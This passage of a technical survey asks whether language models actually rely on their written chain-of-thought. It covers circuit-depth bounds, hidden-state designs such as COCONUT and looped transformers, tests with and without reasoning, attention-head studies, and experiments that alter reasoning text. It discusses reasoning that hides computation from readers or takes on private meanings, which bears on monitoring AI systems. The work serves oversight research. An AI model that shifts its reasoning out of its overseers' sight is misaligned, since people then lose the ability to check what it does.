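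What counts as one layer is partly a matter of convention, so they count gates in a circuit instead. Each gate performs one simple operation on one or two numbers. Adding up $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps, because gates can add them in pairs. Their example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces negative results with zero, which takes 2 steps.
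- The second hidden layer multiplies (1 step), adds up four products in pairs (2 steps) and again replaces negative results with zero (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies (1 step) and adds up four products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The total depth is 9. Strictly speaking, a network's depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, with a limit on the circuit's size to exclude a giant lookup table. Nobody has a practical way to find that circuit for a large network, so the values for real models are upper bounds. The bounds for the Gemma 3 models, calculated by hand at their maximum context lengths, are 4,490 (1B), 6,206 (4B), 8,754 (12B) and 11,662 (27B). Context length has little effect. The bound for the 1B model is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, so doubling the context adds 8 steps.

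The result depends heavily on what one counts as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide this. One can test whether people can answer questions about the computation from the intermediate step alone, or one can ask what training optimised that step to do. Sheffield and colleagues turned the second idea into a more specific rule, which they first published on the blog of the research organisation Redwood Research in September 2026. Under their rule, a step counts as interpretable if three conditions hold:

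- The model first learned to produce these outputs by imitating material that people can understand.
- Its developers have not added other kinds of output, such as hidden states or new tokens without a meaning.
- They have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another type of data.

One can apply this rule before training a model, because it depends only on the design and the training plan. But reasoning that turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning still counts as interpretable under the rule, so a low value doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the text.

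Sheffield and colleagues also let each gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so that several operations fit into one gate. By their count, the depth of Gemma 3 1B is at most 1,954. Its 22 layers with attention limited to 512 tokens take 73 steps each, its four layers with full attention take 79 each, and choosing the output token takes 32. The drop from 4,490 comes from the way of counting and says nothing about the model. For standard transformers they give an approximate formula,

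$$\text{depth} \approx (17 + 4a + b)\,L$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $a$ is the base-2 logarithm of the length of a hidden state, and $b$ is that of the number of tokens, both rounded up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, with $a = 11$ and $b = 15$, so the formula gives 1,976, close to the detailed count.

Most of these steps are additions inside matrix multiplications, so a depth of 1,954 represents far fewer than 1,954 steps of reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an extreme case because each of its 61 layers twice runs a long series of normalisations on 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 steps in total. These normalisations use no learned weights and can't contain any reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues accept that their measure is misleading here.

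The measure works better for large differences between designs. They found no open model with written reasoning that has a depth above 17,000. Among such models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to double only every three to four years. Developers have instead made computations longer by having models write more.

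### Designs that feed hidden states back

Some designs can also return information to the first layer without sampling a token. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) presents COCONUT, which feeds the last hidden state directly into the first layer as the next input. For a model with the dimensions of Gemma 3 1B, each step could then pass on up to 18,432 bits instead of 18. The hidden computation also continues from one step to the next, so after 1,000 steps its depth would be about 1,000 times that of one forward pass, or nearly two million by Sheffield and colleagues' count.

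Full-bandwidth transformers, which Wang, Cai and colleagues proposed in 2026, feed hidden states back into the model while also writing ordinary text. Such a model could write a complete derivation but carry out the long computation through the hidden states. Solving even a very hard serial problem would then no longer show that the model needed the text.

Some designs that pass on hidden states add little depth. Mamba, an alternative to attention, normally updates a hidden state one token at a time, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that the same result can be calculated in parallel, as it can for the swaps. The depth of this parallel calculation grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so they expect Mamba models to be only moderately deeper than comparable transformers.

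A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Two passes through 60 layers have about the same depth as one pass through 120. Looping adds computation before each token, as extra layers would, and the model can still write out its reasoning. It may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger model. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. His description of the final answer as a looped model's only readable output goes too far, as the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains in a blog post on Astra.

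The effect of looping therefore depends on the number of passes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had limited the method to keep the reasoning legible, and that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Outsiders can't check this without details of the design. In a variant where all passes share a single key-value cache, depth instead grows in proportion to the number of tokens, because the first pass at a new position can read results from the last pass at an earlier one.

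Text diffusion models draft many tokens at once and revise them in successive rounds. If only tokens pass from one round to the next, the opaque depth is that of a single round. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma also passes hidden states between rounds. Sheffield and colleagues count these states as opaque, so by their measure the rounds increase the depth substantially. If the states counted as readable, the depth would still be that of a single round. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge a Google DeepMind paper which argues that researchers can often work out what the states encode, but they expect this to get harder as models grow.

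### Accuracy with and without reasoning text

None of these depth values shows whether a given model needs written reasoning for a given kind of question. A practical first check is to ask the same questions with and without reasoning and compare the accuracy. When Mehrafarin and colleagues made this comparison on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B solved almost ten times as many problems with reasoning as without it.

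The experimenter has to make sure the model answers without reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) switched off reasoning in the settings and began the model's reply with "Answer:", so that the answer had to come next. In most of their tests, they also put ten examples with immediate answers in the prompt. With this setup, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of multiplication problems right but almost none of the problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations.

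The contrast fits the argument about serial computation. A circuit of fixed depth can multiply two numbers because it can add up all the partial products in parallel, whereas each nested operation depends on the result of the one inside it. But a large model might have enough layers for a chain of only seven operations, so the failure may be due more to what the model learned to do in one forward pass than to the limits of its design.

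The check is harder with commercial models, because a model may reason in tokens that its developer doesn't show. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tested six commercial models on spatial questions about images. Even when the prompt asked for a direct answer, the models produced hidden reasoning tokens on 51.7% to 100% of queries, depending on the model and the question set. When this happens, comparing "direct" answers with answers after visible reasoning shows only what the visible reasoning adds to the hidden reasoning.

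The lowest reasoning setting solved this problem for some models. With it, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced no hidden tokens, and GPT-6 Astra produced them in 0.3% of its calls on one question set. On the same set, Claude Opus 5.5 still reasoned in 22.8% of calls, down from 77.6%. Gemini 4 Argon did not accept the setting. Without a check for hidden tokens, high accuracy on "direct" questions is weak evidence of what a model can do in one forward pass.

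Strong models can still solve many math problems with reasoning switched off. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of relatively easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* converts such results into the time a person needs for problems that the model solves immediately half the time. This makes models easier to compare, but Claude Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long a typical competitor would take.

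Newer models still benefit from writing. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) gave several commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, a custom tool that got them to write out intermediate reasoning. The models did substantially better in competition mathematics, science and programming with this text than without reasoning. Astra wrote down only the crucial steps, and the paper concludes that it carried out the elementary ones internally. That is plausible, but the text alone can't show how the model got from one written step to the next.

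A low score without reasoning can have causes other than a lack of depth. Sheffield and colleagues note that a model may not use its full ability to find the answer when it has to reply immediately. Training it to answer directly might fix this, but it might also teach the model something new, and the test would then overestimate what the model could do before the training.

Suppose a model gets almost every series of 1,000 swaps wrong without writing text, and almost every one right when it writes. If one forward pass can't do the task, extra positions can't explain the improvement, because they add no depth. The model must have used the content of some of the tokens it wrote. It might have used every row, or only every tenth row if it can do ten swaps at a time. It might also have given the letters a private meaning, like the Catalan program that adds 10 to each number in its notes.

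When Claude Opus 4.5 writes out a derivation for a problem it could have solved immediately, it may use that derivation to reach its answer or may reach the answer without it. The 45% figure can't show which, because it measures the model's performance without written reasoning.

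## Which attention heads read earlier reasoning

A model can use a written derivation only if it gets the right information from the right tokens at each step. Attention heads learn to do this during training, so researchers have to study the trained model to work out what the heads do. They have come closest to a full account in very small models trained on a single task.

### The iteration head

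Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained transformers on tasks in which a program goes through its input one item at a time and updates a state. One of these is the parity task, where the input is a string of 0s and 1s and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. The state $s_0$ starts at 0, and each step combines the previous state with the next bit $x_t$:

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

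For parity, $F$ gives 0 if the state and the bit are equal and 1 if they differ. The last state is therefore 1 exactly when the number of 1s is odd. The model receives the bits followed by an end-of-input mark and then writes every state in order.

To write the next state, the model needs the previous state and the next bit. The previous state is the token it has just written, so the hidden state at the current position already contains it and no head has to fetch it. The bit is harder to get, because the model has to know how many bits it has already used. A circuit with two layers and one head in each can solve this:

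1. The head in the first layer attends to the end-of-input mark and copies its position.
2. The model subtracts that position from the current one and adds 1, which gives the number of the next bit.
3. The head in the second layer attends to the bit with that number, and the feed-forward network computes the new state.

Cabannes and colleagues call this circuit an iteration head, although it needs two attention heads. For the string 1011, the bits are at positions 1 to 4 and the end mark is at position 5.

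| Current position and token | Number of the next bit | Bit | Previous state | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, end mark | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6, "1" | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7, "1" | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8, "0" | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The final state is 1, which is correct because the string has three 1s. Both heads attend only to the prompt and its end mark, but the result still depends on the written text. Changing the second written state from 1 to 0 would make the circuit write 1 and 0 as the last two states, so the answer would be wrong.

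A two-layer model trained on parity learned this pattern. Its first head attended to the end mark at every step and its second head to the matching bit, whatever the bits were. In this model, the pattern was both sufficient and necessary for accurate predictions. When Cabannes and colleagues set every attention weight that the circuit doesn't need to zero, accuracy stayed perfect. When they removed either the first head's attention to the end mark or the second head's attention to the matching bit, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing.

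Neither head depends on what $F$ is, so the same heads should work for other tasks. Cabannes and colleagues tested this by training a model to copy its input, then retraining only the feed-forward network in its second layer on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the training data.

Cabannes and colleagues also tested whether training on one task could prepare a model for another. In the first task, the model multiplied the state by the next number, added 1 and kept the remainder after division by 11. After 200 epochs on this task, the model learned parity in fewer than 100 more, while models trained only on parity took about 1,000. They suspect that parity is slow to learn because the order of the bits doesn't matter, so many solutions compete during training. They suggest that training on code and mathematical texts could similarly give large models reusable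 circuits, but they didn't test this.

Even small models don't always learn the iteration head. When the hidden states were short, some models learned a variant in which the second head attended only to every other input position. A model with a single layer learned to write correct parity steps by some other method. With hidden states of 32 numbers, models that answered immediately did better on strings of up to 32 bits than models that wrote out the steps, because a model can add up all the bits in parallel.

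### Fetching one record at a time

Much larger models behave similarly when they count. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered up to 20 short records through a long text and asked models how many there were. Across 12 groups of models and texts of about 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of immediate answers was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the group.

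Shan and colleagues examined attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to find out why. When these models answered immediately, certain heads at the answer position attended to most of the records at once. Removing those heads changed the count by 54.5% of the true number in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads in the same layers. When the models reasoned, they listed the records. Just before each new item, some heads attended mainly to the next unlisted record, much as the second head in the parity circuit attends to the next bit.

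The list also seems to help the model keep count. In Qwen, a simple classifier used the hidden state at a listed item to predict how many items the model had listed so far, and was right 98% of the time. When the model answered immediately, the same method applied to the records in the prompt was right only 46% of the time. The classifier's accuracy alone doesn't prove that the model uses the count, but Shan and colleagues report that interventions on the hidden states provide evidence that it does, even for lists without numbers.

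A model can still make mistakes when it fetches records one at a time. If each step fails independently with probability $\gamma$, the model counts $N$ records correctly with probability about $(1-\gamma)^N$. With a 2% failure rate per step, it would count 20 records correctly about 67% of the time. Shan and colleagues use this formula to explain why reasoning helps less in longer texts, where each record is harder to find.

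### Heads that read the model's own steps

In both the parity and the counting task, the heads fetch items from the prompt, but in a logical argument the model may also need a conclusion from its own earlier text. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, made an early attempt to trace this in a general language model, Llama-2 7B. They used problems about made-up creatures, so the model couldn't have learned the answers from its training data. In one problem, all tumpuses are bright, every lempus is a tumpus and Max is a lempus, and the model has to work out whether Max is bright.

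In its solution, the model copied "Max is a lempus" and "Lempuses are tumpuses" from the question, then concluded "Max is a tumpus". Before this conclusion, the word "tumpus" had appeared in both the question and the model's own second sentence. Dutta and colleagues first identified the heads whose output favoured the right next word. They then worked backwards through the layers to find which positions those heads, and the heads that fed into them, attended to.

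The researchers found that the model collected the answer word through parallel pathways. Some heads took it from the question, some from the text the model had written, and some from the worked examples in the prompt, where the same word could have a different role. Inferences, such as "Max is a tumpus", had the most heads that collected the word from earlier reasoning. In steps that only copied a statement, heads collected it from the question. All the heads that wrote the answer were in the second half of the model.

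These results show that the pathways exist, and Dutta and colleagues take them as strong evidence that language models use their written reasoning. But the researchers traced the pathways mainly by following attention and translating the heads' outputs into words. They didn't change a written step to see whether the next one changed too. The model was also small by today's standards, and its reasoning followed the form of six worked examples.

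Later studies have relied more on intervention. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) had four models solve logic problems in a fixed notation, writing an updated list of proven facts as they went. Most tokens in these solutions were easy to predict. The uncertain ones were those where the model chose a fact, chose a rule or decided whether to add another fact.

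To find the heads responsible for these choices, Nguyen and colleagues altered a fact or a rule so that a different choice became correct. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the original run into the altered one. If this raised the probability of the original choice, the head carried relevant information. The heads that retrieved facts and rules, about 3% of the total, were mostly in earlier layers than the heads that made the choices. Removing the heads they had identified sharply reduced performance on two other sets of logic problems but only slightly reduced it on a test of general knowledge.

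This is better evidence of influence than attention patterns alone. But when Nguyen and colleagues changed a fact in the problem, they also changed it in the written list. Their test shows that the heads read the fact, but not whether they read it from the question or from the reasoning.

*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) identifies "Reasoning-Focus Heads" in distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. The attention of these heads follows the reasoning while the model writes its answer. The paper also reports that small changes to the model's internal activations during the reasoning can change the answer. Other researchers have described heads with narrower targets, such as the receiver heads in *Thought Anchors*, which concentrate on a few sentences, and heads that copy the last number in the text.

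Removing heads while a model reasons affects what it writes as well as how it reads. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) found that removing selected heads generally lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random heads. But some of the affected models kept writing and never reached an answer, some mixed in people and numbers from the worked examples, and some repeated invalid calculations. In such cases, the model never wrote a good derivation, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that it failed to read one.

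### Removing three heads from Gemma-4-26B

One experiment had the opposite result. Removing heads ruined the immediate answers but left the answers after reasoning intact. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, showed models two pictures with a made-up name, such as "XXX", and asked which of two further pictures was also an XXX. For example, both samples might show three objects in a row, sized small, large, small. One candidate had the same pattern with new objects, and the other reused objects from the samples in a different pattern. Adults tend to choose the shared pattern, while young children tend to choose the familiar objects.

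The experimenters first looked for heads in Gemma-4-26B that affected this choice. They ran the model on pairs of prompts in which the candidates had swapped places, copied one head's output at a time from one run to the other, and measured how much the scores for "A" and "B" shifted. Most heads made almost no difference. The experimenters then zeroed the outputs of the heads that pushed the model most strongly towards the pattern, and repeated the task with and without reasoning. The table gives the share of answers in which the model chose the pattern.

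| Heads removed | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The strongest | 86.7% | 100% |
| The three strongest | 50% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 60 answers, because the model saw each of 30 problems in both orders. Chance level is 50% with two candidates, and a model that always answered "A" would also get 50%.

The immediate answers depended on the three heads. With reasoning, the model could answer without them, so removing them hadn't damaged it in general. The model must have at least two ways to reach the same answer, only one of which requires these heads.

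The second route may well run through the text. Minegishi and colleagues found that models typically described the pattern in words before comparing the candidates with it. Once the model has written that the objects go small, large, small, other heads can read those words, and the final answer no longer requires a direct comparison of the pictures. But the reasoning also gave the model many more positions at which to compare the pictures internally, and the second route may depend on those comparisons instead. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing the text so that it described the wrong candidate as the match. Minegishi and colleagues did not do this, and they leave open how the second route works.

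It is also unclear which route the undamaged model uses when it reasons. Both routes lead to the same choice, so the model might use either or both. The experiment shows only that the second route is enough when the first is missing.

Minegishi and colleagues also suggest that this separate route explains why reasoning helps weaker models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, chose the pattern in 42.5% of cases without reasoning and 99.9% with it. The explanation is plausible, but they removed heads only from a model that already chose the pattern 99.7% of the time without reasoning, so reasoning could hardly improve its results.

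### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Two papers from 2019 disagreed about whether researchers can legitimately skip such experiments and read a model's reasons directly from its attention weights. Both studied recurrent networks, an older design that processes words in order, with a single attention layer added.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights don't explain a model's predictions. They compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance: how strongly the prediction responded to a small change in the word's vector, and how much it changed when they deleted the word. The measures often agreed only weakly. They then left the rest of the trained network unchanged and either shuffled the attention weights or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that gave nearly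 the same prediction. They often found very different weights that barely changed the prediction, and argued that the original weights therefore can't be the reason for it.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each example, which doesn't show that any trained model would produce such weights. They trained complete networks to make similar predictions with different attention, then tested whether the alternative weights were as informative as the originals by putting each set into a simpler network that processed each word without its context. This network did better with the original weights, so training had given them some information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that on some tasks a network with equal weights for all words did about as well as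 one with learned attention, and concluded that those tasks couldn't show whether attention explains a model's predictions.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that more than one set of attention weights can fit the same prediction, as in the egg example, where two very different sets gave outputs of 7.96 and 7.72. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights can still be informative. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that attention patterns are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers have to test by intervention.

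Low attention to earlier reasoning also doesn't prove that the reasoning had no influence. In the parity circuit, the heads give no weight to the earlier written states, yet changing one of those states changes everything that follows.

Removing heads is a better test, but Dutta and colleagues warn that other heads may take over when one is missing, so a head can matter even if removing it changes nothing. They also found that setting a head's output to zero disrupted the model, so they replaced the output with an average instead.

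A programming error can lead researchers to the wrong heads. A learned matrix mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared setting numbers to zero before this mixing, which removes one head, with doing so afterwards, which removes a bit of every head. On a copying task, the results of the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The paper also recommends using a measure that can detect small changes in confidence, and comparing the chosen heads with similar ones on examples not used to choose the heads.

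By these standards, the Gemma result is good but incomplete. Minegishi and colleagues zeroed the heads before the mixing, and they showed on a separate set of visual puzzles that removing these three heads did more harm than removing three random ones, but they report no such comparison for the picture-matching task. Because the model chose the pattern every time after reasoning, the removal could also have lowered its confidence without changing any of the 60 answers.

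## Testing the route by changing the text

To test whether an answer depended on a particular sentence in the reasoning, an experimenter can change that sentence and leave the model intact. Removing an attention head can show that the head matters, but not whether the answer depended on that sentence. Anyone who can supply the start of a model's reasoning and have the model continue it (prefix completion) can run this test.

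### The procedure

The test has five steps, shown here with the egg problem:

1. Record a reasoning text that the model wrote for the question.
2. Choose a change, such as "8 left" for "9 left", and work out which answer would follow if the model used the new text. Here it is 16 dollars instead of 18.
3. Give the model the text up to and including the change. Then either let it write the rest of its reasoning or make it answer immediately.
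4. Compare its answers with those it gives from the same point in the original text.
5. Repeat the test with a control change of about the same size that shouldn't affect the answer, such as "9 remaining".

If the software draws tokens at random, the answers vary even without a change, so the experimenter needs many continuations of each text. These are invented results for 100 of each:

| Text supplied | Answer 18 | Answer 16 | Other |
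|---|---|---|---|
| "9 left" (original) | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| "8 left" (change) | 41 | 52 | 7 |
| "9 remaining" (control) | 94 | 1 | 5 |

The model answered 18 much less often with the changed number than with the control, and nearly all the answers that changed from 18 became 16. This is good evidence that the model used the 8. If those answers had been scattered over many numbers, the change might only have confused the model. If the control had reduced correct answers by as much, the new wording or the interruption would have been the cause, not the number.

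### Cutting, altering, rewording and replacing

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran four versions of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained as an assistant, and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote 100 reasoning texts per question, averaging four sentences each.

In the first test, the experimenters cut each text short after every sentence and asked the model for its answer. They recorded how often this matched the answer after the full text, and summarised the results as the area over the curve of match rates. For example, if the answers match in 40%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of cases after zero to four sentences, the average height of the curve is 0.70 and the area over it is 0.30. A value near zero means the model would have given the same answer without the text.

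In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the tested model continued from there. The table shows both areas for five of the eight sets, along with how much reasoning changed accuracy.

| Questions | Text cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
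| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The written reasoning had a large influence on the model's answers in algebra and almost none on its answers to easy science questions. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. The areas for inserted mistakes are higher throughout, though perhaps partly because the model generated new sentences after the mistake, which can change an answer by chance.

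Multiple-choice questions can hide the effect of a mistake inserted into the reasoning. In one problem, the correct answer was 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model correctly calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%. The correct choice, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%. If the model had picked it, the answer would have stayed the same even though the mistake had affected the calculation.

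Cutting a text short can also hide the contribution of a step that matters only later. In the egg problem, a model forced to answer right after "9 left" may do no better than before, because it still has to multiply by 2. The curve then stays flat after the step that supplied the 9 and rises only after the multiplication. On AQuA, the answers rarely matched the final one until the last two sentences. To test whether an earlier sentence contributed, the experimenter has to change it and let the model continue.

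In the third test, a model that couldn't see the question paraphrased the beginning of the reasoning, and the tested model wrote the rest. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so the benefit didn't depend on the exact wording. Lanham and colleagues didn't paraphrase the whole text because its last sentences usually state the answer, and a paraphrase would preserve it.

The fourth test replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy on any of the eight sets. This ruled out extra positions as the source of the reasoning's benefit for that model. The result doesn't hold for all later models, since Brauer and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 can pass useful information through dots.

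### Model size and difficulty

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, using only the share of questions on which reasoning changed the answer. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the share fell as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. They suggested that a capable model may be able to predict the answer confidently without the written reasoning.

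*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the size comparison with Llama 2 and Pythia models, using both the original measure and a normalised version. As its title suggests, the original measure's main weakness is that it partly reflects accuracy, because a model that answers correctly both with and without reasoning gives the same answer twice. The measure also can't show whether the model used the reasoning when it was present.

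Changing a step while the model reasons avoids that problem. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They used only questions that the model had first answered correctly in at least three steps. This table shows how often the altered step led to a wrong answer:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) |
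|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's accuracy with unaltered text was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% on the three sets, so the text had more influence where the model was weaker. But the alterations also differed, because Jia and Mu changed numbers and arithmetic signs on GSM8K and inserted false claims on the other sets. They therefore ran the missing combinations. False claims on GSM8K misled Gemma in only 6.5% of cases, whereas changed numbers in hard arithmetic problems did so in 64.5%. The size of the change hardly mattered, as adding 1 to a number had almost the same effect as doubling it.

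The distilled model fits the pattern less well. It was misled less often on MMLU than on GSM8K, which Jia and Mu attribute to a trained habit of checking and to their selection of longer texts. The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are too high because the scoring software sometimes counted a correct answer as wrong. In a random sample that two people checked, Gemma's rate was 24% instead of 44%, still above the 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K.

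### When the model repairs the error

An unchanged answer has at least two explanations, since the model may have ignored the altered step or may have noticed the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu had another language model sort the continuations into these two groups, but the result depended almost entirely on how that model was prompted. Among the continuations that did not end in an error, the share classified as ignoring the change ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the prompt, while the number of wrong answers stayed the same.

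A model sometimes corrects a mistake openly, by writing something like "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". But Barez and colleagues describe models that make a mistake in their reasoning and later use the correct value without comment. They take this as evidence that the answer came from computation beyond the written steps.

This is right for the altered step, but it may not hold for the text as a whole. Suppose someone changes "9 left" to "8 left" and the model then writes "9 × 2 = 18". The 8 did not influence the answer, but the newly written 9 may have influenced it greatly. If the model instead writes "8 × 2 = 16" and still answers 18, it has not used its written calculation. An experimenter should therefore check both the final answer and which value appears in the lines after the change. Changing those later lines as well, and then asking for the answer immediately, prevents the model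 from writing a correction.

Models also repair mistakes that they make themselves, not only those inserted by researchers. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each reasoning step against a supplied context, found that 49.5% of texts with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. In some of these, a later step corrected the problem, and in others the model relied on remembered facts that agreed with the context.

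Some researchers want to measure the repair itself. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserts an unhelpful thought at the start of the reasoning and lets the model continue reasoning so that it can recover. The loss of accuracy shows how often the model fails to recover. A small loss is not evidence that the model ignores its reasoning, because it may have recovered by writing more.

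### Following one changed number

A change is most informative when the experimenter can calculate exactly what should happen next. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, used two tasks of this kind. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen-2.5-1.5B to multiply numbers digit by digit, and to find the path through a grid of numbers that has the largest sum. The path starts at the top left and moves only right or down. For each cell, the model writes the best sum so far:

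$$D_{i,j} = \max(D_{i-1,j},\, D_{i,j-1}) + W_{i,j}$$

Here $W_{i,j}$ is the number in the cell, and the other two terms are the best sums for the cells above and to the left.

Models trained to answer directly already had difficulty with two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones, while models trained to write the steps were almost always right. The experimenters then replaced one intermediate number in each written solution with a random one and let the model continue. They counted a test as successful only if the output matched what the procedure would produce from the altered number.

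In one case, the model was multiplying 8493 by 7 as part of a larger problem. The experimenters changed the first carry from 2 to 4:

| Digit of 8493 | Original calculation | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21: write 1, carry 2 | 21: write 1, carry **4** |
| 9 | 63 + 2 = 65: write 5, carry 6 | 63 + 4 = 67: write 7, carry 6 |
| 4 | 28 + 6 = 34: write 4, carry 3 | 28 + 6 = 34: write 4, carry 3 |
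| 8 | 56 + 3 = 59: write 59 | 56 + 3 = 59: write 59 |
| Result | 59451 | 59471 |

The model wrote 59471. It could have computed the correct product from the digits in the question, but it used the false carry. The result differs from the original only in the predicted digit, so general confusion is a very unlikely explanation.

The method failed more often for multiplication than for grids, and the most common cause of failure was a shortcut. In one case, the experimenters changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by the 1 in the thousands place. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still wrote the correct product for 7967 × 1000. It seems to have copied 7967 from the problem instead of assembling the product from the digits it had just written. The other failures were errors in adding the partial products, partial products that didn't match the digits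 computed for them, numbers lost in copying, and miscellaneous errors.

The shortcut shows that a model can write down a value and respond to it in the next step without using it for the result. One test on one line isn't enough, because the same model used its carries when multiplying by 7 but not when multiplying by 1.

Comparing the output with a calculated prediction also keeps experimenters from misreading unchanged answers in the grid task. If the sums above and to the left of a cell are 14 and 20, changing the 14 to 17 shouldn't alter the result, because 20 is still the larger number. An experimenter who looked only for changed answers would wrongly conclude that the model had not used the 17.

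Zhu and colleagues also tested how much of the text the model needed. It did about as well when they removed the connecting words from its training solutions and left only numbers and symbols. Replacing each intermediate result in the multiplications with one special vector also made almost no difference. On four-by-five grids, where the vectors had to represent larger numbers, accuracy fell by 9%. When one vector had to cover two neighbouring cells, the model could no longer calculate most of the larger values.

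These results are very clear, but they come from a model that had learned a single procedure from many examples in a fixed format. A general model that chooses its own way of solving a problem has more opportunities to take shortcuts.

### Measuring changes in confidence

A model's answer may stay the same although the model becomes much less confident in it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed a measure that detects this, called normalised logit difference decay (NLDD). A logit is the score that the model gives a token before softmax. The margin $m$ is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any other token. The experimenters corrupt one step, cut off the rest and compare the margin with that of the clean text:

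$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If it falls to −2, so that a wrong token now scores higher than the correct one, NLDD is 150. If it rises to 6, NLDD is −50. Ye and colleagues first divide both margins by a constant that reflects how widely the model's scores vary, but this constant cancels out in the formula. Dividing by the clean margin is what makes models comparable.

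They also limited the size of the changes. A corrupted step, such as "15 × 2 = 32" in place of "15 × 2 = 30", could be at most two tokens longer or shorter than the original. It also couldn't raise the model's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is, by more than a factor of 1.5 in arithmetic or 3.5 in the other tasks. They used paraphrases as a further control.

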